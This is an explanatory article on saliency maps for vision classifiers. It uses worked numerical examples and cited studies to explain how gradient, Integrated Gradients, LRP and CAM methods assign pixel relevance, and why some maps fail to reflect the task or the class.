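# Task-dependent relevance in saliency explanations of vision models

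## What a saliency map is, and where the task enters a vision model

A saliency map is an image-sized array of scores that shows how much each pixel mattered to one output of a computer vision model. People usually display it as a heat map over the original picture, with bright areas where the scores are high. These models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody writes down the rules a network ends up following, so developers and auditors need other ways to find out what an output was based on. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) list satisfying regulators, debugging models and uncovering learned bias among the things people hope explanation methods in general will help with.

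Whether a pixel matters can change with the task, even in the same photograph. For example, a photograph might show a brown dog with a red collar on a beach, with a red ball beside it on the sand. If the task is to name the animal, the dog's pixels matter. A model naming the scene needs the sand and the water and could do without the dog. A model giving the colour of the ball needs a small patch of red, plus whatever identifies the ball.

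Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a set of images in which this holds by design. They cut out objects of ten kinds (backpacks, birds, dogs and so on) and pasted them into scenes of ten kinds (bedrooms, bamboo forests, corn fields and so on), making 1,000 images for every pairing of object and scene. They then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, on the same 100,000 images. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's accuracy went from 94.0% to 95.5%. When they greyed out the scenes instead, the scene network dropped to 9.8% and the object network scored 93.1%. These test-set averages show that object pixels matter far more to the object network than to the scene network. Yang and Kim claim only this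 relative importance, since nobody knows the true importance of any single pixel.

### From pixels to a score

The input features of a vision model are the numbers that make up the image. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, comes to 150,528 of them: three colour intensities for each of 50,176 pixels. A classifier (a model that assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes) turns these numbers into one score per class. The raw score is the class's logit, and it can take any value, positive or negative. A function with the name softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

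$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

where $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and the sum runs over all classes.

An explanation needs a target score, the single output number it explains. This is usually a logit, because a class's probability also depends on the logits of the other classes. Suppose the logits for dog, cat and sofa are 3, 1 and 0. Softmax gives dog a probability of 0.84. If a change to the image lowers only the cat logit, to −1, the probability of dog rises to 0.94, although the evidence for a dog has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives this reason for using logits in a companion technique, which generates an artificial image that scores highly for a class. It also uses the logit for its saliency maps.

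Their maps come from the gradient of the target score, which is a list of slopes, one for each input feature. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. For example, a toy model with two pixels and the score $S = 2x_1 - 0.5x_2$ has the gradient (2, −0.5), so a small change to the first pixel moves the score four times as far as the same change to the second, and in the opposite direction. In a deep network, the slopes differ from image to image and hold only for small changes, but they are read the same way. Simonyan and colleagues describe the high-scoring pixels as those that need to change the least to affect the class score the most.

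Researchers have since devised many other ways to produce the scores, some of which cover parts of the image and record what happens to the output. According to the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, all of these methods take an input and a chosen output, and return one score for each input feature's relevance to that output. Any procedure that does this is called an attribution method. Simonyan and colleagues called their result an "image-specific class saliency map", which is accurate because changing either the image or the class requires a new map.

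### Two meanings of "saliency"

In vision science, "saliency map" is an older term with a different meaning. Itti and Koch (2001), in *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention*, trace it to a 1985 model by Koch and Ullman, in which the map records how conspicuous each location in a scene is. Their example is a red dinner jacket among black tuxedos. Liesefeld, Lamy and colleagues (2024), in *Terms of debate*, a glossary that 21 attention researchers negotiated, define salience as local feature contrast, meaning how much an item differs from its surroundings in colour, orientation or another feature.

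Vision scientists distinguish stimulus-driven attention, which such contrasts attract whatever the viewer is trying to do, from goal-directed attention, which the viewer gives to whatever the task requires. The review *The Changing Landscape* describes Yarbus's recordings of eye movements over a single painting, which showed that where the viewer looked changed with the task.

A saliency map in machine learning is supposed to show what mattered to a model, whether or not it is conspicuous. The older sense of salience, conspicuousness, can be called "visual salience." The red ball on the beach has high visual salience under every task, because it is a small red thing on pale sand, but it may be irrelevant to a model that names the scene. Visual salience and relevance also often coincide, because photographers tend to put the subject of a picture where it stands out. A map that merely followed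 contrast would therefore highlight the right object in many photographs, and a person looking at the map couldn't tell that it was following contrast rather than showing what mattered to the model.

### Three places where the task enters

The target score depends on more than the image. It can be written as

$$S_c(x, t; \theta)$$

where $x$ is the image, $\theta$ the trained weights, $c$ the output under explanation and $t$ a task cue, meaning an added input such as a question or a prompt. (An ordinary classifier has no $t$.) The task can reach the model through any of the last three.

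Training is the most thorough of these routes. Yang and Kim trained their two networks on the same images with different labels, which produced two sets of weights with nearly opposite dependence on objects and backgrounds. Training fixes the task before the model receives the image to be explained, and the same task applies to every later image. The scene network names scenes and can't be asked to name a dog instead.

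The person making the map chooses which output to explain after the model has processed the image. The network that Simonyan and colleagues used had 1,000 classes and produced a logit for each, any of which could serve as the target score. They displayed maps for the highest-scoring class, which is a common default but still a choice. This choice matters in an example from the chapter *Saliency Maps*, where the network VGG-16 labels a photograph of an octopus "eel" with a probability of 70%, and the chapter's maps for that photograph are therefore maps for "eel". Someone who wanted to know what in the picture favoured a different class would have to select that class's logit and compute the map again. The network's weights and all the intermediate values it computed from the image would stay the same.

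A task cue works in between, arriving with the image and changing the computation without retraining. The beach photograph includes a red collar and a red ball so that the cue can be changed on its own. "What colour is the ball?" and "What colour is the collar?" have the same answer, so the weights, the image and the target score (the logit for "red") can all stay fixed while the relevant pixels move from one object to the other. Most pairs of questions don't isolate the cue in this way. Comparing the map for "What animal is this?" with the map for "What colour is the ball?" changes both the cue and the target score, so a difference between the maps could come from either.

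### How an attention layer lets a cue reweight the image

Many current models use an attention layer to combine a cue with an image. The model first divides the image into small square patches, perhaps 16 by 16 pixels each, and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its content. The attention layer multiplies each patch's vector by learned weight matrices to get two new vectors, a key for matching and a value that holds the content to pass on. It computes a third kind of vector, the query, from the cue in a similar way.

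It then compares the query $q$ with the key $k_i$ of every patch $i$ by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A large dot product is a good match. The layer divides each one by the square root of the vectors' length $d$, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range, and applies softmax across the patches:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

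The attention weights $a_i$ are positive and sum to one. The output is the average of the patches' values $v_i$, weighted by $a_i$.

Suppose there are only three patches, one on the dog, one on the ball and one on the sea, and the query from a question about the ball gives them match scores of 0, 2 and 0 (again invented figures). Softmax turns these into attention weights of about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, so the output consists mostly of the ball's content. A question about the animal produces a different query, which might give scores of 2, 0 and 0, and the weight of 0.79 moves to the dog. The patches' keys and values are the same in both cases, so changing the query alone gives the dog patch about seven times as much weight.

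Some models take the queries from the text and the keys and values from the image, which is called cross-attention. Others put patches and words in one sequence and use self-attention, where queries, keys and values all come from that sequence. If an earlier layer has mixed the question into the patch vectors, the keys and values will also differ between questions, and the clean separation in the three-patch example no longer holds.

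An attention weight is one kind of gate, a quantity computed inside the network that multiplies other features and so sets how much they contribute. When a patch's weight is close to zero, very little of its content gets through that layer, however conspicuous the patch is. But the weight applies to only one layer, and the patch's effect on the target score also depends on what its value vector contains and what later layers do with it, so the attention weight does not by itself measure the patch's relevance.

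### What the scores depend on

A saliency map consists only of pixel scores, but those scores can depend on the task as well as the image. Adebayo and colleagues define an explanation map as an object of the same shape as the input, which specifies only its format. A gradient method computes the pixel scores from the image, the model's weights, a target score and, if there is one, the cue.

The gradient of the two-pixel model is (2, −0.5). If retraining on another task changed the weights to (−0.5, 2), the map's two scores would swap even though the image stayed the same. The map does not depend on the image, because the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, as Adebayo and colleagues point out. Two unrelated photographs would therefore get identical maps.

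The output of an edge filter, by contrast, depends only on the image. This classical image-processing method marks the places where brightness changes sharply, and it involves no training, classes or question. For the beach photograph, it returns the same outlines of the dog, ball and shoreline whether the task is to name the animal or the scene.

Real attribution methods fall somewhere between the two, and a method's formula is not enough to determine where. The weights may appear in the formula and still have little influence on the map. Adebayo and colleagues found that some well-known methods produce maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge filter. Determining how much a given method differs from an edge filter therefore requires experiments that change the weights, the target score or the cue while holding the rest fixed, and measure how much the map changes.

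Even if every method passed, a second doubt would remain about whether a statement about pixels explains an output at all. *Saliency Maps* discusses a photograph of ramen that a network correctly labels "soup bowl". One method highlights the eggs and the area around the chopsticks, while another highlights the egg and the upper part of the bowl. *Saliency Maps* acknowledges that there is no ground truth for what the network used. Even if there were, and a map matched it, the map could leave out what distinguishes one task from another. "What colour is the ball?" and "What shape is the ball?" concern much the same region of the beach photograph, so an accurate map could highlight the ball for both. A person who had only the two maps would not learn that one answer depended on colour and the other on shape.

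## How gradients and relevance propagation assign importance to pixels

Gradient and relevance-propagation methods start from one chosen output and work backwards through the network to the image. They can propagate different quantities, so two maps of the same photograph for the same logit can mean different things. One map might show how sensitive the score is to a small change in each pixel, while another might divide the score itself among the pixels.

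The methods depend on how a network's units work. A unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant called its bias, and usually applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. When the ReLU returns zero, the unit is off, meaning it adds nothing to the next layer. A small change to its inputs normally leaves it off.

### The plain gradient and SmoothGrad

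The plain gradient is the list of slopes that Simonyan and colleagues used for their maps:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

A single backward pass computes the gradient of the chosen class's logit with respect to every pixel. The pass starts with a 1 at that logit and a 0 at every other logit, and the steps after that are the same for every class. The signal moves back layer by layer and is multiplied by the weights along the way. At each ReLU, it passes unchanged if the unit was on and stops if the unit was off.

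A colour pixel has three slopes, one per colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three, so their maps show how sensitive the score is to a pixel, but not whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

Plain gradient maps often look speckled. *Saliency Maps* explains that slopes fluctuate a lot over small distances, because training rewards correct answers and not smooth gradients. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces the speckle by adding random noise to the image many times, computing the gradient for each noisy copy and averaging the results:

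$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_i(x + \eta_k), \qquad \eta_k \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad usually averages the gradients of about 50 noisy copies of the image, with a noise level σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. The resulting map still measures sensitivity, averaged over images close to the original. Some noisy copies contain pixel values that no real image could have, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these copies.

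### From a sensitivity to a share of the score

Gradient×Input multiplies each slope by the pixel's own value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside et al., 2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. A positive product means the output would fall by about that amount.

The two-pixel model $S = 2x_1 - 0.5x_2$ shows how a pixel's contribution to the score differs from the score's sensitivity to that pixel. Suppose the pixels have the values 0.1 and 0.8. The slopes are 2 and −0.5, so the score is more sensitive to the first pixel. Multiplying each slope by its pixel's value gives contributions of 0.2 and −0.4, so the second pixel contributes more in absolute terms. The contributions add up to the score, −0.2.

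In a deep network, the slope describes only small changes, and setting a pixel to zero can be a large one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example in which this goes badly wrong:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The function equals $x$ when $x$ is below 1 and then saturates, meaning it stays at 1 for all larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the function is flat, so the gradient and Gradient×Input are both 0. Yet $x$ is the only input, and raising it from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

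SmoothGrad helps very little here. With σ = 0.4, which is 20% of the distance from 0 to 2, only about 0.6% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average slope is about 0.006.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed Integrated Gradients to solve this problem. The method needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image, averages the slopes along the way, and multiplies each average by the distance that the pixel has travelled:

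$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the saturation example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in the output.

Integrated gradients differentiates the target score, as the plain gradient does, but runs the backward pass at many points along the line from a baseline image to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of the attributions to within 5% of its exact value.

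### What completeness does and does not guarantee

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the pixels' scores add up to the difference between the target score for the image and the target score for the baseline:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

The proof applies the fundamental theorem of calculus to a path. Adding up the slopes along the path gives the total change between its endpoints. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the computation by comparing the two sides, and using more points if they differ.

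Completeness fixes the sum of the pixels' scores but not how that sum is divided among them. A useless method that gave every pixel an equal share of the difference in output between the baseline and the image would also be complete. A method that followed a curved path from the baseline to the image instead of a straight line would be complete too, and it could produce a different map. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally, but a method may also average over several paths, so their result doesn't determine a unique division.

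Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line between these points, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$. An older method from economics changes one variable at a time, averages the results over every possible order, and attributes half the change to each variable. Both attributions are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective". A reader could not tell from either pair of numbers that the function takes a minimum.

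### How the encoding and the baseline enter the map

Gradient×Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, so the scores depend on how colours are encoded as numbers. If the dog on the beach were black and the file stored black as 0, the dog's pixels would score zero, however much the network relied on them. Many networks first shift the pixel values so that zero stands for an average colour, and pixels of that colour then score zero.

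For example, suppose a pixel has a value $x$ of 0.2, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the model's score is $S = 2x$. Gradient×Input gives 0.4. A developer then subtracts 0.5 from every pixel and adds 1 to the score to compensate. The new model, $S = 2x + 1$, has the same slope and gives the same output for every photograph, but the pixel's value is now −0.3, so Gradient×Input gives −0.6. The explanation now shows the pixel opposing the output instead of supporting it, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

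*Saliency Maps* describes a 2019 experiment in which Kindermans and colleagues added a constant shift to all the images and adjusted the bias of the network's first layer to compensate. The predictions and gradients stayed the same, but explanations changed.

Integrated Gradients uses the difference between a pixel and its baseline, so in the one-pixel example it gives 0.4 under both encodings if the baseline remains a black image. If the software keeps using a baseline of zeros after the shift, the result is −0.6. With a white baseline, it is −1.6, because the baseline is much brighter than the pixel. All three values are valid, but each comes from a different comparison, so a map is hard to interpret without knowing its baseline.

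Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that the model scores near zero and that contains no signal. They suggest a black image for object recognition, and note that an image of random noise also contains no objects. With a black baseline, a black pixel still receives zero attribution because its value is the same in the input and the baseline.

### Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation

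Two other methods change what happens at the ReLU during the backward pass. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced Deconvnet, which selects one unit, sets the other activations in its layer to zero and runs the network's operations in reverse. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is the same as computing a gradient, apart from the ReLU step. At each ReLU, Deconvnet passes the signal back only if it is positive, whether or not the unit was active during the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), also requires the unit to have been active.

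With $z$ for the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass and $R$ for the signal arriving from above, the three rules are:

$$\text{gradient: } R\cdot\mathbf{1}(z>0), \qquad \text{Deconvnet: } R\cdot\mathbf{1}(R>0), \qquad \text{Guided: } R\cdot\mathbf{1}(z>0)\cdot\mathbf{1}(R>0)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Four invented units show what each rule passes back.

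| $z$ | $R$ | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To explain a class, both methods can start from the same value of 1 at the class's logit, but the values that reach the image are neither slopes nor shares of the score. In $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, for instance, the ReLU's output is subtracted, so the signal that reaches it is −1 and both methods block it. They return 0 even at $x = 0.5$, where the function isn't saturated and its slope is 1. Blocking negative signals tends to make pictures cleaner, but it also removes much of what distinguishes one class from another.

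### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, distributes the score backward through the network. The chosen logit starts with a relevance equal to its value, and all other logits start with zero. Each unit then passes its relevance to the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until the relevance reaches the pixels. A ReLU passes relevance through unchanged.

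The contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ is its activation times the connecting weight, $a_i w_{ij}$. Under the ε rule, the relevance of unit $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

where $z_j$ is the sum of the contributions to unit $j$. The small constant ε prevents the fraction from exploding when $z_j$ is close to zero. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets it to 0.001. If ε is negligible and there are no biases, each layer's relevance adds up to the target score, so LRP has its own form of completeness.

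Suppose a unit with a relevance of 2 received contributions of 3 and −1. The ε rule gives these inputs 3 and −1 in turn. The α1β0 rule considers only positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(0, a_i w_{ij})}{\sum_{i'} \max(0, a_{i'} w_{i'j})}\, R_j$$

The α1β0 rule gives the inputs 2 and 0. It is named for its weights, and belongs to a family of rules that multiply positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, with α − β = 1 so that the total stays the same. With α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs would receive 4 and −2. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommends this setting because it produces sharp heat maps. All three divisions add up to 2. Under α1β0, a pixel's relevance is its share of the positive contributions, so the map cannot show evidence against the class.

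Shrikumar and colleagues proved that the ε rule is identical to Gradient×Input for networks built from ReLUs and similar piecewise-linear parts, provided that ε shrinks to zero and $z_j$ includes the unit's bias. When a unit $j$ is on, $z_j$ then equals its activation $a_j$. The relevance that $j$ receives from the layer above contains $a_j$ as a factor, and the relevance it passes down has $a_j$ in the denominator, so these factors cancel. The same thing happens at every layer, and the score itself cancels at the top. This leaves the pixel's value times the gradient, which is the sum over all active routes of the product of the weights along each route.

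The ε rule therefore has the same problem with zeros. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) points out that an input of zero cannot receive any relevance and recommends special rules for the first layer. A larger ε makes the map differ more from Gradient×Input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses ε = 0.1, which reduces the relevance passing through weakly activated units and gives a smoother result.

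The treatment of biases also matters. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two networks that always produce the same output:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, both networks output 1. If the denominators leave out the biases, the ε rule gives the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in one network and 2 and −1 in the other. Both pairs add up to 1, but they differ because the networks implement the same function differently. If the denominators include the biases, both networks give 3 and −1, the same as Gradient×Input. These add up to 2 because the remaining −1 is assigned to the bias. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, since it uses only gradients of the function as a whole.

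Sundararajan and colleagues say that LRP tackles saturation by using a baseline. In their own saturation example, however, the ε rule still gives $x$ a relevance of 0, because the hidden unit is off at $x = 2$ and the output of 1 comes entirely from a bias.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops before it reaches the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, in which a layer slides many small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to the feature maps $A^k$, usually those of the last convolutional layer. They average it over all $Z$ positions to get one coefficient per map, and add up the maps with these coefficients:

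$$w_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The final ReLU sets positions that count against the class to zero. For the network VGG, the result is a 14 by 14 grid, which software stretches over the image and rescales from 0 to 1. A bright area means that filters with a positive average influence on the class responded strongly there. Brightness does not measure how sensitive the score is to a pixel or how much of the score that pixel contributes. The target can also be something other than a class. Selvaraju and colleagues apply the method to the answers of models that take a question about an image.

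Grad-CAM can misplace importance because it averages the gradients over each feature map and applies the resulting coefficient at every position. A later layer may use a feature map in one part of the image but not in another. Suppose a feature map has two positions, both with an activation of 4, and the class score equals the activation at the first. The gradients are 1 and 0, so their average is 0.5. Grad-CAM therefore gives both positions a score of 2, although the second has no effect on the class score.

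HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin (2020) introduce in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, removes the averaging step. It multiplies each activation by the slope at its own position, which gives 4 and 0 in the example. For networks with a single fully connected layer (one in which every output draws on every input) after the last convolutional layer, they prove that HiResCAM highlights only locations that increase the class score. They offer no such guarantee for networks with several such layers.

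ResNets and DenseNets avoid this problem because they average each feature map over all positions before a single final layer. The gradient is then the same at every position in a feature map, and averaging it changes nothing, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce identical saliency maps at the last convolutional layer.

People comparing the maps by eye may well prefer the less accurate ones, since a map can cover an object neatly without showing what the network used. Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet and a DenseNet so that the two methods would differ, and showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet. For 18 of the 20 object classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map more focused on the named object.

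### Maps that highlight what a network cannot use

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, presented at IJCAI 2025, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau tested this weakness on a network that could not use the bottom of its input. They removed the last pooling step from VGG16 and permanently set to zero the weights connecting the lowest 9 of the 14 rows of its feature maps to the rest of the network. Neighbouring positions in the feature maps cover overlapping parts of the image, so some pixels below the cut could still affect the output through higher rows. The bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows, which make up 24% of its area, could not.

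After training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this network's first choice was correct for 66.5% of the validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the cut. It was therefore a realistic classifier for which one image region was certain to be irrelevant.

They then made two sets of 100 images, each with an animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the unusable part. They made one set by joining slices of two real photographs and the other with an image generator. They scored each saliency map by dividing its strength in the bottom region by its strength over the whole image, where strength is the square root of the sum of the map's squared values. A correct map should score 0.

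On the joined photographs, Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 on a scale of 0 to 100. Six other methods of the same family ranged from 19.9 (ScoreCAM) to 51.7 (EigenCAM), and HiResCAM scored 0. Results on the generated images were similar. These scores are not percentages of the highlighted area. A map with the same score at every pixel would get about 49, so Grad-CAM put less weight on the unusable region than such a map, but far more than the correct amount.

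In the same paper, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove a theorem suggesting that training is not the cause. For a simple network with random weights, more than 20 filters and no connection to the lower half of the image, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image is not completely black, including in the disconnected half. The proof covers only untrained networks with one final layer, so they needed the experiment as well.

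HiResCAM got a perfect score, but it never highlighted some pixels that could affect the output. The full version of the paper, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024), reports that HiResCAM's maps were blank over 61% of the image, although the network was cut off from only 24%. The extra blank area was a band of pixels bordering the cut-off region. It arose because stretching a 14 by 14 grid over a photograph treats each position as though it depended only on the pixels directly beneath it, while the convolutions gather information from a wider area.

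## Why maps for different classes on one image can look alike

When a backward method explains a second class on the same photograph, only the starting logit changes. The two maps can therefore differ only if the choice of logit still affects the result at the pixels. Under some rules, it has very little effect there.

### Two classes in a network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two pixels, two hidden units and two classes, A and B. The pixels have the values $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, and the network computes

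$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 4, \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = 2$$

$$S_A = h_1 + h_2 = 6, \qquad S_B = h_1 - h_2 = 2$$

Both ReLUs are active, so the scores simplify to $S_A = 2x_1$ and $S_B = 2x_2$. For this image and others close to it, the score for class A depends only on the first pixel and the score for class B only on the second.

Gradient×Input gives the correct map for each class. The gradients are (2, 0) for A and (0, 2) for B, and multiplying them by the pixel values gives maps of (6, 0) and (0, 2).

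The α1β0 rule of LRP, which passes relevance back only along positive contributions, does worse. For A, it divides a starting relevance of 6 between $h_1$ and $h_2$ in proportion to their contributions of 4 and 2. The unit $h_1$ received 3 from the first pixel and 1 from the second, so it passes back 3 and 1. The unit $h_2$ received 3 and −1, so it passes its entire relevance of 2 to the first pixel. The map for A is (5, 1).

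For B, $h_1$ contributes 4 and $h_2$ contributes −2. The rule leaves out $h_2$ and assigns the whole relevance of 2 to $h_1$, then again splits it three to one between the pixels, so the map for B is (1.5, 0.5). The first pixel therefore gets 83% of the relevance for A and 75% for B, even though a small change to that pixel would not change B's score.

The error occurs because the rule counts only positive contributions. The first pixel adds 3 to B's score through $h_1$ and subtracts 3 through $h_2$, for a total of zero, but the rule drops the −3. Guided Backpropagation has a similar problem. It gives the true gradient, (2, 0), for A, but gives (1, 1) for B because it blocks the negative signal at $h_2$.

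### Why extra layers make the maps more alike

Under the α1β0 rule, $h_1$ always passes 75% of its relevance to the first pixel, and $h_2$ always passes 100%. Every map for this image is a mixture of these two patterns, so the first pixel's share is between 75% and 100% for any class and any last-layer weights.

Now suppose another layer of two units sits above $h_1$ and $h_2$. One unit passes 60% of its relevance to $h_1$ and 40% to $h_2$, and the other does the reverse. The first pixel then receives either 85% or 90% of the relevance, depending on which of these units it starts from, so the range has shrunk from 25 percentage points to 5. With one more layer of the same kind, the range runs from 87% to 88%. The class scores sit above these layers, so the choice of class hardly changes the first pixel's share.

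Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved that this happens in general. Each layer's division of relevance is a matrix, and under a positive-only rule none of its entries is negative. The map is the product of these matrices applied to a vector $r$, which holds the relevance at the chosen logit and zeros elsewhere:

$$R = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, r$$

As the number of layers grows, the product approaches a matrix of rank one, which can be written as $c\,\gamma^\top$ for two fixed vectors $c$ and $\gamma$. Multiplying it by $r$ gives $c\,(\gamma^\top r)$, which is $c$ times a single number. Choosing another class changes the number but not $c$. Software rescales maps before displaying them, which removes the number, so every class gets the same picture.

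The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to have a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal (two non-negative columns are orthogonal when no position is non-zero in both). Layers in which every unit connects to every unit below meet these conditions. Convolutions mix only neighbouring positions, so convergence across the whole image is slower. A real network also has a finite number of layers, so the influence of the last layers shrinks but doesn't vanish completely.

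Sixt and colleagues measured how similar the maps for different classes are in practice, using 200 validation images for each of three networks. They compared each image's map for its true class with its map for a random class, using a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The methods that converge scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. On the ImageNet network VGG-16, the α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a single image were almost identical.

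Another test replaced the relevance at the top with random numbers and checked whether two different random starts led to maps pointing in the same direction. The maps did so for nearly every method with a modified backward rule, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 (1 means the same direction). These methods included LRP with α = 2 and β = 1, so allowing some negative relevance did not prevent convergence at that setting. Much larger values of α and β did prevent it, but the maps became noisy.

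The two methods in the test that did not converge were the LRP rule that amounts to Gradient×Input, whose matrices contain negative entries, and DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input backward and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues switched off that interaction, DeepLIFT converged as well. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, also found that changing the class label barely changes the output of most modified backward rules.

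A common compromise in LRP uses the signed rule for the fully connected layers at the top of the network and an αβ rule for the convolutions below. On VGG-16, this made the maps respond to changes in the top layers, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole regions, while the fine detail within each region stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which averages over all positions before its final layer, the compromise did not solve the problem.

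These results apply when the output being explained changes but the activations stay fixed. Asking the model a question changes the activations, and positive-only rules do well in tests that change them this way.

### Guided Backpropagation as image recovery

Guided Backpropagation removes negative signals at every ReLU, and which signals are negative depends on the class, so it does not reduce to a fixed product of matrices. It is still insensitive to the class, but for a different reason, which Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) worked out in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*.

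Nie and colleagues started with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. For each patch of the image, Guided Backpropagation adds up the filters that responded to the patch and have a positive weight for the chosen class. A filter responds when it resembles the patch at least a little. Averaging many such filters cancels their random differences and leaves the patch. Another class selects a different random half of the filters, but their average is the same. They prove that with enough filters the result approximates the input image for every logit. On the order of a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels and three colours are enough for an error below 0.1.

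The plain gradient of the same network is random noise, which fairly reflects the network's random weights. Deconvnet also gives noise in this simple case. But if the network has max-pooling layers, which keep only the strongest response in each small area, Deconvnet approximately recovers the image, as Guided Backpropagation does.

The theorem is about untrained networks, and Nie and colleagues note that the argument does not apply directly to trained ones, but their observations on a trained VGG-16 agree with it. They made maps of a tabby cat photograph for the highest-scoring class and several classes picked at random. The plain gradient changed greatly from class to class, while the Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation maps, which are much easier to look at, stayed almost the same.

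### A logit can change while the prediction does not

The plain gradient responds to the class, but it has its own problem, because a single logit contains more than the network's prediction.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function $g(x)$ of the image to every logit multiplies each exponential by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels in the division, so each image keeps the same probabilities. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that $g$ can be any function, so someone could give a classifier almost any gradient map without changing its predictions.

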